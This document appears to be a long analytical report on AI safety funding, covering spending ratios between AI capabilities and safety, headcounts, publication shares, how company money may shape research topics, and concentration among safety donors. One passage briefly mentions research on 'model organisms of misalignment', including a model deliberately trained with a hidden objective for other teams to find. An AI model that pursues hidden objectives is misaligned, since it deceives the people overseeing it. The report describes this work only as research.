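A matched ratio can still be misleading if one side's category is too broad. Under the OECD's broad definition of AI, a start-up that uses AI to manage batteries could count as both AI and energy. The IEA's own figures put AI at almost 30% of venture capital and energy at almost 7%, a ratio of only about 4 to 1. This ratio is preferable because the IEA applied the same rules to both sectors.

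Most energy start-ups aren't domain applications of AI, however. The same calculation for AI-linked climate companies and AI drug discovery gives much larger ratios.

| Smaller side, 2025 | $ billion | Ratio with all AI firms | Ratio with AI models and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy start-ups (IEA) | 27.0 | 10 | 4–5 |
| AI-linked climate companies (PitchBook) | 6.6 | 39 | 17–22 |
| AI drug discovery (New Market Pitch) | 2.7 | 96 | 41–54 |

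The last column is the better guide for the climate and drug rows. The drug discovery ratio is very sensitive to when large deals close. If Isomorphic's $5 billion round had closed a year earlier, the ratio would have been about 34 instead of 96.

| Ratio | Result | Same year? | Same kind of spending? | Same stage of payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI venture capital to safety grants, 2025 | 460 to 1 | Yes | No | Roughly |
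| Capex to safety grants, 2026 | 390 to 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Developers' other R&D to all safety spending, 2025 | 7–29 to 1 | Nearly | Mostly | Partly |
| AI to energy venture capital, 2025 | 10 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Auditing published ratios

A wiki page on AI safety funding puts the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending at 10,000 to 1. But the page's own figures, over $100 billion for capabilities and $250–400 million for safety, give a ratio of roughly 250–400 to 1.

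We can catch such errors quickly by starting with the side we know better and using the claimed ratio to calculate the other. If safety spending is $250–400 million a year, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 implies $2.5–4 trillion a year for capabilities. If capabilities spending is $100 billion, the same ratio implies only $10 million for safety. The whole safety field spent about that much in 2017, but Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million in 2024.

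An earlier copy of the page, *Safety Spending at Scale*, gives a ratio of 100–150 to 1, based on $700 million to $1.25 billion of safety spending. It also cites a model that starts from about $500 million. The page warns that the figures depend heavily on the definition of safety spending, but changing the definition would not resolve the contradiction between the ratio and the inputs printed beside it.

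Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), from the newsletter of an AI investment firm, is more careful. It puts the 2025 spending of 11 major American safety organisations at $133 million, less than frontier developers "burn in a day". If that is true, the developers spend more than $48.5 billion a year, and the ratio is more than 365 to 1.

The developers' side of the claim is supported if "burn" means total costs. OpenAI's costs of about $34 billion in 2025 and Anthropic's operating expenses of $12.65 billion come to $128 million a day, and even a small part of Google DeepMind's budget would raise the total above $133 million. But investors often use "burn" to mean a company's costs minus its revenue. OpenAI lost about $21 billion in 2025, or $58 million a day, so the claim is less certain under that definition.

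The safety figure measures what organisations spend, which is better than measuring what funders promise, but its coverage is incomplete. The $133 million is less than a quarter of the year's philanthropic commitments, and it excludes UK AISI and the developers' own safety teams. At $128 million a day, OpenAI and Anthropic would take four to five days to spend as much as all of Manifund's funders committed in 2025. With those commitments as the safety figure, the ratio is still striking, but it is 82 to 1 instead of 365 to 1.

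Another popular figure is 2,000 to 1. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of a podcast with the technology critic Tristan Harris, attributes it to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, but doesn't give the numbers behind the ratio. The figure doesn't appear in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), his evidence to a US Senate forum on AI risk, though he may well have used it elsewhere.

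That statement contains a different ratio. Russell cites a *Financial Times* article by Ian Hogarth, then chair of the British government's AI taskforce, for the claim that eight organisations raised $20 billion in the first three months of 2023 to develop AI as capable as people. Russell puts this at about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation for the same period. Both figures cover the same months, but the foundation funds many fields of science, so the ratio is a comparison with American public science and does not measure safety spending. The $20 billion probably includes Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which was announced that January but spread over several years.

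Multiplying can also test the 2,000 to 1 claim. With $566 million of grants, the ratio would require over $1.1 trillion of spending in a single year, far more than the four companies' capex in 2025. With Air Street's $133 million, it would require $266 billion, less than their capex. So one can get 2,000 to 1 or more for 2025, but only by comparing almost all data-centre construction with a handful of nonprofits.

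### Counting people

Effort can be measured in people as well as money. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the AI safety field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one full-time worker or the equivalent in part-time workers. About 600 do technical research and 500 do other work, such as policy and advocacy. The author listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess for each.

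The true number is probably higher. The count leaves out people at AI companies who work on safety only part of the time, and one reader pointed out that successive versions had kept revising earlier years upwards. The reader estimated that, if this pattern continues, the true figure is 50–100% above the current technical count, or 900–1,200. Small errors also inflate the count, such as one organisation that appeared twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other.

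80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a broader estimate that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. Olson (2026) suggests in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats perhaps 300 to 500 people, which is less than half of the 1,100. Olson's estimate is based on how AI companies staff safety-related roles, which probably explains much of the difference.

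A headcount for AI development is harder to find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development since 2010. These aren't comparable with the 1,100 people in the safety field, because they cover 16 years of advertisements, while the 1,100 is the number of people at work in one year. OpenAI's staff of about 3,000 in 2025, quoted in the discussion of the field-growth count, is a better match, although it includes people in sales and administration. The ratio of this one developer's staff to the whole safety field is 2.7 to 1.

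OpenAI's R&D expense was 34 times the year's safety grants, so the gap in money is more than 12 times the gap in people. The reason is spending per person:

| 2025 | OpenAI | AI safety field | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 1,100 | 2.7 |
| R&D expense or grants per person | $6.4 million | $0.51 million | 12.4 |
| Total | $19.2 billion | $0.57 billion | 34 |

The spending ratio is the ratio of people multiplied by the ratio of spending per person (2.7 × 12.4 ≈ 34). More than half of OpenAI's R&D money went to Microsoft for computing, which a headcount leaves out. The per-person figures are rough, since some of the 1,100 people work for AI companies and aren't funded by grants.

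The ratio of headcounts is more useful for comparing how many people work on each problem, and the ratio of funding for comparing who can afford large experiments.

### Counting papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown project that tracks research, found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that these made up about 2% of all AI research, or one safety article for every 49 others. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that an earlier edition found a 5% share among American authors for 2017–2021.

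We can estimate a slightly higher share from ETO's newer data. ETO's *AI safety* reports that American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles in 2019–2024, 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine as roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be close to 3%, or a ratio of about 35 to 1. The rise from 2% to 3% may not be real, because ETO changed its underlying database between the editions.

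The same figures show more than three times as many papers on AI and medicine as on AI safety. But in venture capital, AI for medicine looks very small compared with AI in general. Hospitals and universities do much of the medical research, and venture capital counts don't include their budgets.

ETO's definition of safety is deliberately very broad, and the machine-learning model that applies it produces some false positives. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a narrower definition and a more selective set of papers. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 by their titles and abstracts, with separate categories for work on fairness and on factual errors. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, when there were 11 other papers for each safety paper. The 2026 figure covers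 only two of the three conferences because the third hadn't yet taken place.

The narrower definition gives a larger share because the conferences attract the researchers most interested in general-purpose models, while ETO's 2 million articles include many on uses of AI in fields such as medicine and engineering, where safety in this sense rarely comes up.

Paper ratios come out smaller than money ratios partly because a paper counts once whether it cost $5,000 or $50 million, so the count again leaves out the cost of computing. Developers also keep some of their most valuable capabilities research secret, which keeps it out of the count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures safety's share of what AI companies publish, but its author doubts that this share closely reflects the companies' priorities.

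The remaining reason is that many safety papers are funded by money that no safety total includes. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The method misses some links, perhaps a tenth of those to organisations, but most of the other papers were presumably funded from ordinary university or company budgets. A full count of the money behind safety papers would therefore need to include part of those budgets.

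### Whether the gap is closing

AI safety funding rose relative to capex in 2026. Capex in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. If capex for the whole year grows at that rate, the 2025 total was about $397 billion.

| | 2025 | 2026, expected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex ($ billion) | 397 | 730 | 1.8 times |
| Safety grants ($ billion) | 0.566 | 1.852 | 3.3 times |
| Ratio | 701 to 1 | 394 to 1 | −44% |
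| Gap ($ billion) | 396 | 728 | +332 |

Grants grew faster than capex, so the ratio fell, but the dollar gap still widened because capex started from a base 700 times as large. Grants would have had to rise by more than $330 billion in a year to stop it from widening. The dollar gap is a poor measure of progress because it would have grown whatever safety funders did.

The ratio falls despite the uncertainty in the grant totals. Even with the highest estimate for 2025 and the lowest for 2026, grants grew by a factor of 2.6. Fitzgerald reports that the third quarter's capex was 84% of the 2024 total, which puts 2024 at about $250 billion. Coefficient Giving's safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to over $1 billion in 2026, so the ratio of capex to its giving fell from about 1,490 to at most 730.

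The trend is less encouraging when safety funding is compared with research spending. OpenAI's R&D expense grew by a factor of 2.5 in 2025 and Coefficient's safety giving by 2.1, so the ratio between them rose from 46 to 55. In 2026, OpenAI's computing budget and Coefficient's giving will both roughly triple. Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use grew nearly fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, faster than any estimate of the growth in safety grants. Much of the extra capex may be going to serving customers, but the capex ratio still doesn't show that safety research is catching up with capabilities research.

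Headcounts can't settle the matter. In the field-growth count, technical safety staff grow by 21% a year, and a reader of the post guessed 30–40% for capabilities staff. But the safety figure was calculated as if each organisation had always had its present number of staff, so it includes only growth from new organisations and misses growth within existing ones.

### A template for reporting a ratio

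Readers should be able to recalculate the ratio and see what would change it. The entries below use the research spending ratio as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Result, as a range | 7–29 to 1 |
| Larger side | R&D other than safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, $17.3–31.4 billion |
| Smaller side | Safety spending by those companies, philanthropists, UK AISI and CAISI, $1.1–2.6 billion |
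| Year | 2025, except that UK AISI's budget runs from April 2025 and CAISI's figure is for 2026 |
| Kind of spending | Mostly research, with some training, testing and policy work on the safety side |
| Stage of payment | Expenses for companies, budgets for governments, commitments for philanthropists |
| Money on both sides | Companies' safety research subtracted from their R&D |
| Known omissions | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other governments |
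| Input that matters most | Safety's share of company R&D, assumed to be 1.5–10% |
| Date of the data | Manifund's table as of 1 November 2026 |

A one-sentence summary should give the range and the main assumption: "In 2025, for every dollar that OpenAI, Anthropic, philanthropists and two government institutes spent or promised for AI safety, the two companies spent roughly $7 to $29 on other research, assuming that 1.5–10% of the companies' research was on safety."

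## Testing whether company money changes what AI researchers study

AI companies outspend safety funders many times over, but that doesn't show whether company money changes what researchers study. The money could pay for work that would have happened anyway, or add new work without displacing any. Measuring its influence requires comparing what researchers study with what they would have studied without it. None of the main studies of AI research makes that comparison well, but they show that companies attract most new AI PhDs, have far more computing power than universities, and publish on different topics. Studies of other sciences use better methods and give a rough idea of how much company money could contribute to the difference in topics.

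### Four ways for money to steer research

Salaries can move people to topics a company cares about. Access to computing determines which experiments a researcher can run. Grants can influence people the company doesn't employ, and control over publication can affect which results everyone else builds on.

| Channel | What would show an effect | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | People who join a company change topics more than similar people who turned down an offer | Company and university researchers study different topics, perhaps because companies hired people who already worked on theirs |
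| Computing | Researchers who narrowly win an allocation of computing change topics, and those who narrowly miss out don't | Papers that use more computing cover different topics, because some topics need more of it |
| Grants to universities | A group's topics shift after a company grant that it won partly by luck | Groups with company grants study what the company wants, because it chose groups that already did |
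| Control over publication | Company reviewers block or delay papers on some topics more than on others | A company publishes little on a topic, perhaps because it has done no such research |

The main difficulty is that companies choose whom to pay. Suppose 60% of papers by researchers who joined companies are about language models, compared with 30% for researchers who stayed at universities (all these percentages are invented). If the shares were 50% and 25% before the first group moved, the joiners' share rose by 10 percentage points and the others' by five. The estimated effect of joining is the extra five points, a sixth of the current 30-point gap between the groups. This estimate could be too low, because company grants may have shifted the university researchers' topics too.

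### Where AI researchers work

The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, according to a 2023 article in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. Companies' hiring of AI faculty from universities also rose eightfold from 2006. MIT Sloan describes the article as evidence that companies are pricing academics out. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a review of industry's role in AI research, also gives a figure of 70% for new PhDs and links this brain drain to companies' large presence at AI conferences.

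These figures show who employs AI researchers, but not whether anyone changed topic after moving. A student who wrote a thesis on language models and then joined OpenAI may have kept working on the same topic. Faculty departures could matter more in the long run, because professors who leave also stop training students in their area.

The *Science* article attributes companies' success in hiring and their advantage in computing to higher spending. It compares $340 billion of AI spending by industry worldwide in 2021 with $1.5 billion from American government agencies outside defence that year. The ratio of 227 to 1 greatly overstates the gap between private and public money because it compares companies worldwide with part of one government.

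### The computing gap

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. In 2021, industry's image-recognition models had on average 29 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as academia's. On 20 standard tests of AI performance, companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020.

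Industry still produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), and Epoch AI found none from academia. The earlier 96% figure covers only the largest models, so the drop to 90% probably doesn't mean that universities are catching up. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most often used for AI) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

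An academic who runs four GPUs all year uses about $105,000 of computing at $3 per GPU-hour, the invented price used earlier for NVIDIA's gift. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, nearly 50,000 times as much, but this compares one researcher with a whole company. Dividing the $5 billion by OpenAI's roughly 3,000 staff in 2025 gives about $1.7 million each, or 16 times the academic's computing. The ratio per researcher is higher because many of those staff do no research. The per-person figure is more useful for comparing everyday experiments, while the total matters for a project that needs thousands of chips at once.

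Public computing centres help, but they can't meet demand. Demand for GPUs on Canada's national research platform grew 25-fold in the decade after 2013, and the platform could meet only a fifth of it in recent years. In the United States, researchers at the universities that do the most research made up about 71% of users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Expanding these resources could therefore narrow the gap between universities and companies without doing much for smaller universities. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that public efforts will widen access but probably won't do much to close the divide, and that evidence on what would close it is lacking.

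The computing gap matters here only if it changes what people study, and the evidence that it does is weak. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. Papers that used more computing tended to get more citations, but the amount of computing was not strongly linked to the subject, the research method or whether the authors worked in academia or industry.

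This counts against the idea that computing largely determines what researchers work on. But the review covers only published papers, so it misses ideas that researchers gave up on for lack of GPUs and the largest experiments that companies keep secret. Both omissions would make the link between computing and topics look weaker than it is.

The link between computing and citations isn't clearly causal either, since successful groups can get computing more easily. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines papers from leading conferences on language processing. The claim in its title is compatible with Hao and colleagues' result, because papers that used more computing could get more citations on average while many that used little still do well.

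National computing programmes could provide a better test, because they turn some applicants away. Researchers just above and just below the cut-off should be similar in most ways, but only those above it get the computing. If their topics then changed and the other group's didn't, the computing would be the likely cause. The comparison should include abandoned projects, which researchers could report in a short survey.

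### Whether AI research has narrowed

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) looked for changes in the range of topics in AI research. The researchers picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints (papers shared before or without peer review) posted up to August 2020. They used a program to group words that often appear in the same abstracts into topics, and had 557 topics left after removing vague ones.

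They measured diversity in three ways. The first is how evenly papers are spread across topics, and the second is how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each has. The third, the Rao–Stirling index, combines the two by adding up *p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ × *d*ᵢⱼ for every pair of topics, where *p* is a topic's share of papers and *d* is the distance between two topics. The result is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random.

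For example, suppose half of all papers are about images and half about language, and the distance between the topics is 0.2. The index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, with the 2 included because each pair counts in both orders. If the language papers were instead about symbolic logic, at a distance of 0.8 from images, the index would be 0.4. If logic then shrank to 10% of papers and images grew to 90%, the index would fall to 0.14, even though researchers were still working on both topics.

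The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, according to the two measures that account for topics' shares. Some checks with other methods showed a decline. The main result is therefore that AI research stopped broadening, which is a weaker claim than that it narrowed.

Companies' research was narrower than everyone else's. Larger collections of papers tend to cover more topics, so Klinger and colleagues compared samples of equal size, repeatedly drawing 1,000 post-2015 papers involving companies and 1,000 others. The company papers were less diverse on all nine versions of the three measures. Companies specialised in language, images, recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware behind large models. Academic researchers did relatively more on medical scans, healthcare, epidemics, ethics and law.

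The evidence is weaker at the level of individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations from 2018 to 2020, adjusting for the year and how much each published. In 15 of their 18 estimates, companies' research was less diverse than that of other organisations, but only five were statistically significant at the 5% level. The published table marks all 18 as significant, which doesn't match the numbers printed beneath them.

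Half of the 18 estimates also have a design problem. They adjust for everything constant about each organisation, and an organisation's status as a company rarely changes, so it is unclear what is left to estimate. Two of the other nine estimates pass the test. The direct comparison of papers is more convincing, although it can't show why companies' research is narrower.

The elite universities MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford had some of the least diverse research, along with Google and Microsoft. The universities' research may be narrow because they work closely with companies, or because deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) attracted strong researchers everywhere. The estimates for individual organisations are very uncertain, so a ranking would be unreliable.

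Companies' choices of research topic may spread to other researchers through citations. AI papers with company authors get about twice as many citations as others, according to Klinger and colleagues' figures in *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). Other researchers could be following companies' interests, or they could be citing the papers because they are useful. For example, companies seem more likely to release code, which makes a paper easier to build on.

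The data end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they miss most of the recent growth in spending. A topic's share can also fall while its number of papers rises, just as climate's share of venture capital fell in early 2026 while its funding grew. Symbolic methods lost share in the 2010s, but 94% of the AI papers in the study date from after 2012, so the number of papers on symbolic methods may well have grown. A repeat of the study with data to 2026 should report the number of papers on each topic as well as its share.

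### Which risks company papers cover

Company research on safety has also concentrated on particular topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 (about 12%) were about safety or reliability, broadly defined to include problems such as bias.

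Companies increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, and paid less attention to bias and other problems that arise once people use a system. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, copyright, persuasive or addictive features, and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Commercial interests could explain part of this pattern. A paper showing that a chatbot is addictive could help a regulator or someone suing the company, whereas better alignment makes the product more useful. But companies have an advantage in alignment and pre-release testing because they have the models before anyone else, so they might choose the same topics even without fear of lawsuits.

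The sample also affects which topics appear neglected. A hospital's study of AI in diagnosis would be missing unless one of the 11 organisations took part. Klinger and colleagues found four of the six universities to be particularly narrow in their research, so they aren't a good guide to what academics would study without company influence. Whether the pattern is a problem also depends on which harms matter most. Someone mainly worried about catastrophe might want companies to do even more alignment research.

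Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more access to data on how people use AI systems. This could double as an experiment. If a company gave access to a random half of qualified applicants, and that half then published much more than the other half about problems in everyday use, lack of data would explain at least part of the gap.

An older study shows the risk of predicting topics from incentives. Delaney and colleagues sorted the 80 company safety papers they had found into nine approaches and considered how much reason companies had to pursue each. They identified three neglected areas:

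- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the problem;
- multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting with one another;
- safety by design, which includes systems with mathematical proofs of how they will behave.

Anthropic has since become a leading producer of research on model organisms. In 2025, for example, its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged other teams to find it. Google DeepMind has helped fund the call for multi-agent research mentioned earlier. Companies' interests can change within a year or two, so a count of their past papers is a poor guide to which topics they will never study.

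### How much it costs to change a scientist's topic

Medical research provides better evidence on whether money changes what scientists study. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses scientists' decisions about whether to apply for this money to estimate how much it takes to change the direction of their research.

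He first measured how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to the aims of each call for proposals. Two documents score highly if both often use terms that are rare elsewhere. He then compared this score with the money available and the likely number of competitors. If scientists are equally willing to compete for $1 million close to their usual work and $4 million further away, they must regard the extra distance as a cost of $3 million. (These two sums are invented.)

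Scientists' decisions to apply for funding depended far more on how similar their research was to the call than on the money offered. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times as large an effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile. Getting a scientist to change research direction by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between projects, took a fourfold increase in expected funding. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year.

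This money changes the direction of research only slightly. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually similar next project, while testing one for a virus related to HIV would be about as similar as an average next project. The scientist would want about four times as much money to choose the HIV-related project over the dengue one. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), he estimates that a 30% change of direction would take roughly $4 million.

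Myers also checked whether winning a grant changes what a scientist publishes. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call for proposals, but both effects faded after four to five years. Targeted grants may still be good value because they seem to attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

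Persuading AI researchers to change topics probably costs less than persuading biomedical scientists. Biomedical scientists often need new equipment that costs over $100,000, while an AI researcher can usually run a different experiment on the same chips. Scientists also have to spend grants on research, whereas a company can raise a researcher's salary. The scientists who answered the NIH's funding calls had established specialities, but many AI researchers are students or recent graduates who haven't settled on one.

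Myers's $4 million estimate therefore can't be taken as the price of getting AI researchers to change topics. But if the change costs even a fraction of that, modest grants will mostly pay for work close to what the recipients already do. The Alignment Project's average grant was £450,000, or about $600,000, far below Myers's estimate. Its many applicants may mostly have been people whose work was already close to alignment.

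Company money could have a large effect on the field as a whole even with high switching costs. A company can hire new graduates who already like its topics, which will change the mix of research without anyone switching. Myers's estimates don't capture this effect because he studied researchers' willingness to change topics.

### What happens when companies replace public funders

In 2004, the US government cut DARPA's funding for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research. Babina, He and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* before testing how such cuts affect research.

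The study used grant records from 22 American universities for 2001–2017 and found 61 federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. The recovery suggests that politics or budget problems caused the cuts, rather than a lack of ideas in the field. The study followed about 1,300 people who depended on these programmes and, for comparison, 16,700 who depended on programmes without large cuts. The test suggested for climate funds uses the same kind of comparison.

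| Outcome | Effect of a large federal cut |
|---|---|
| Researcher's total funding | 14% lower |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | 29% higher |
| Publications | 15% lower |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent in a given year | Roughly doubled, compared with an average of 0.23% |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | About 80% lower |

The lost papers tended to be more basic and more widely cited, while the extra patents had fewer citations than usual. More than 40% of company-owned patents belonged to the company that had funded the researcher, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance. Contracts with companies usually gave the sponsor broad rights over the results, while federal grants generally left researchers free to publish or start a company.

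The researchers lost money overall and came to rely more on companies at the same time, so the study can't fully separate the two effects. The rise in patents suggests that the source of the money mattered, because a shortage alone should have reduced patents as well as papers. An earlier version, *The Color of Money*, found that researchers with a larger share of federal funding were more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established company, so private grants may also lead more people to move into industry.

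The result is better evidence about the openness of AI research than about its topics. The study measured who owned the research results and what form they took, but not whether researchers changed subject. Its publication data cover only biomedical journals, so most computer science papers are missing. Public funding for AI has also grown in recent years, so company money often adds to a university's public grants rather than replacing them. In those cases, a professor could take on a company project and continue all their other work.

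### Control over publication

In the best-known case of a company opposing its own AI researchers' work, Google objected to the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's research on AI ethics, lost their jobs. Google said Gebru had resigned, which she disputed. Klinger and colleagues argue that companies that depend on deep learning have a strong incentive to play down the technology's weaknesses.

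One dispute shows that a company can put pressure on researchers, but not how often this happens. Counting cases would require records from companies' internal reviews, including how many papers on each topic the reviewers approved, changed, delayed or blocked. Companies could publish these totals without revealing the papers. The totals would still miss papers that researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal. An anonymous survey of current and former employees could help estimate how many there were.

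We can't answer the question from published papers alone, because companies also keep some work secret to avoid helping attackers or competitors. To show that a company suppresses criticism, we would need to find that its reviewers hold back embarrassing results more often than equally sensitive results that make the company look good.

### Reasons other than company money

Deep learning could have taken over much of AI research even without company funding. Many of its main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they became practical at scale only in the 2010s, when researchers had large datasets and GPUs, chips originally developed for video games. Once the methods worked, researchers had an obvious reason to switch to them. Klinger and colleagues also cite economic models in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology even when society would gain from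 preserving alternatives.

Companies also do safety research that universities can't. An academic with four GPUs can't train a frontier model to see whether dangerous behaviour appears as models get larger, and outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. Companies' focus on alignment and pre-release testing could therefore reflect a sensible division of labour, in which they do the work that needs their models and universities do the rest.

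But much of the rest needs data on how people use AI, which companies also hold. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* lists data, computing and staff as sources of companies' advantage. A university can study copyright law without a company's help, but it would struggle to find out whether a chatbot is addictive without records of how often people return to it.

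Safety's share of papers at leading machine-learning conferences has grown sharply since 2019, even as company spending on AI rose steeply. Company money therefore can't have pushed safety out of the field as a whole, though the share might have grown faster without it. A more plausible concern is that company money reduces research on topics that companies have a reason to avoid and that outsiders can't study without the companies' models or data. Addictive features are one such topic. Alignment gets most of the attention in arguments about funding, but companies clearly have no reason to avoid it.

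## How a few large donors influence safety research

Coefficient Giving made about 72% of the 2025 safety grants in Manifund's table, so a research group that it turns down may have few other places to apply. Coefficient Giving's share should fall to about 54% in 2026 if the other funders meet their targets. Donors clearly decide which safety organisations exist and how big they get, but it is much harder to show that they have changed which questions researchers ask.

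### How concentrated the money is

| | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving ($ million) | 409 | 1,000 |
| All funders in the table ($ million) | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |
| Effective number of funders | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The last row is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the funders' shares. It would be 1 if a single funder gave everything and 13 if all thirteen gave the same amount.

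Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million for 2025 lowers its share for that year to 69%. Using the low estimate of $1.557 billion for all 2026 grants raises its 2026 share to 64%. Its share falls from 2025 to 2026 whichever figures are used, but perhaps by only five percentage points.

The effective number of funders may be even lower than three, because some of the same people advise or fund several of them. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, also supplied almost half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz helped choose that fund's grants in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and now evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences.

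A group with several funders can still depend on one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters and links their diversity to the group's independence. But in September 2025, Coefficient gave FAR.AI a three-year grant of $28.7 million. If the total was only slightly above $30 million, about 95% of it came from Coefficient.

Coefficient is much less dominant in safety research as a whole. Including the British and American government institutes lowers its 2025 share of funding from 72% to 62%. Also including developers' spending on their own safety research, estimated earlier at $477 million to $1.9 billion, lowers it to between 16% and 36%. Coefficient therefore has the most influence over researchers who work outside both companies and government.

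### How a donor's choice becomes research

Donors influence research most directly by publishing a list of topics and offering money for work on them. According to Manifund, Schmidt Sciences ran three calls for safety research proposals in 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability and multi-agent safety. It doesn't accept unsolicited proposals, so an academic who wants its money has to submit a proposal that fits one of those topics.

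The Corrigibility Research Fund covers only research on how to build AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. More than 100 applicants competed in its first round for eight awards totalling $132,000, though many may already have been interested in corrigibility. The awards averaged $16,500, far below Myers's estimates of what it costs to get a biomedical scientist to change research direction.

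Donors can also fund their own ideas. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is offering a $5–20 million prize for starting inspections between frontier AI companies, aimed at security risks before a model's release. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) asks founders to start organisations and lists initiatives that Coefficient wants to see. Funding ranges from $200,000 for a new group to more than $200 million for one ready to expand.

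Large grants can create a research programme almost at once. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is slightly more than Coefficient's total giving to technical safety in 2025. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the group needs. Coefficient is the only funder for now, so its judgement will matter again when the conditional money is due. Some of the base grant is for regranting, so Resolution will also choose which outside research to fund.

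As Resolution describes them, the terms do not require a particular scientific conclusion. It plans to look for ways to be more confident that a system is aligned, or for evidence of why alignment is hard. Coefficient chose the broad subject and the leader, but the researchers apparently have considerable freedom within that subject.

Coefficient Giving's staff also influence how much grantees ask for. The funder says its grantmakers encouraged some groups, including Redwood Research and Epoch AI, to propose bigger plans. It has also suggested that grantees budget more for computing and salaries. The size of a grant may therefore reflect the funder's ambitions as much as the researchers'.

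Small, early grants can matter a lot. In August 2023, four of Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund (2026) treats this like an early investment in a start-up and calculates that the "stake" grew 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regranting programme had given away in total.

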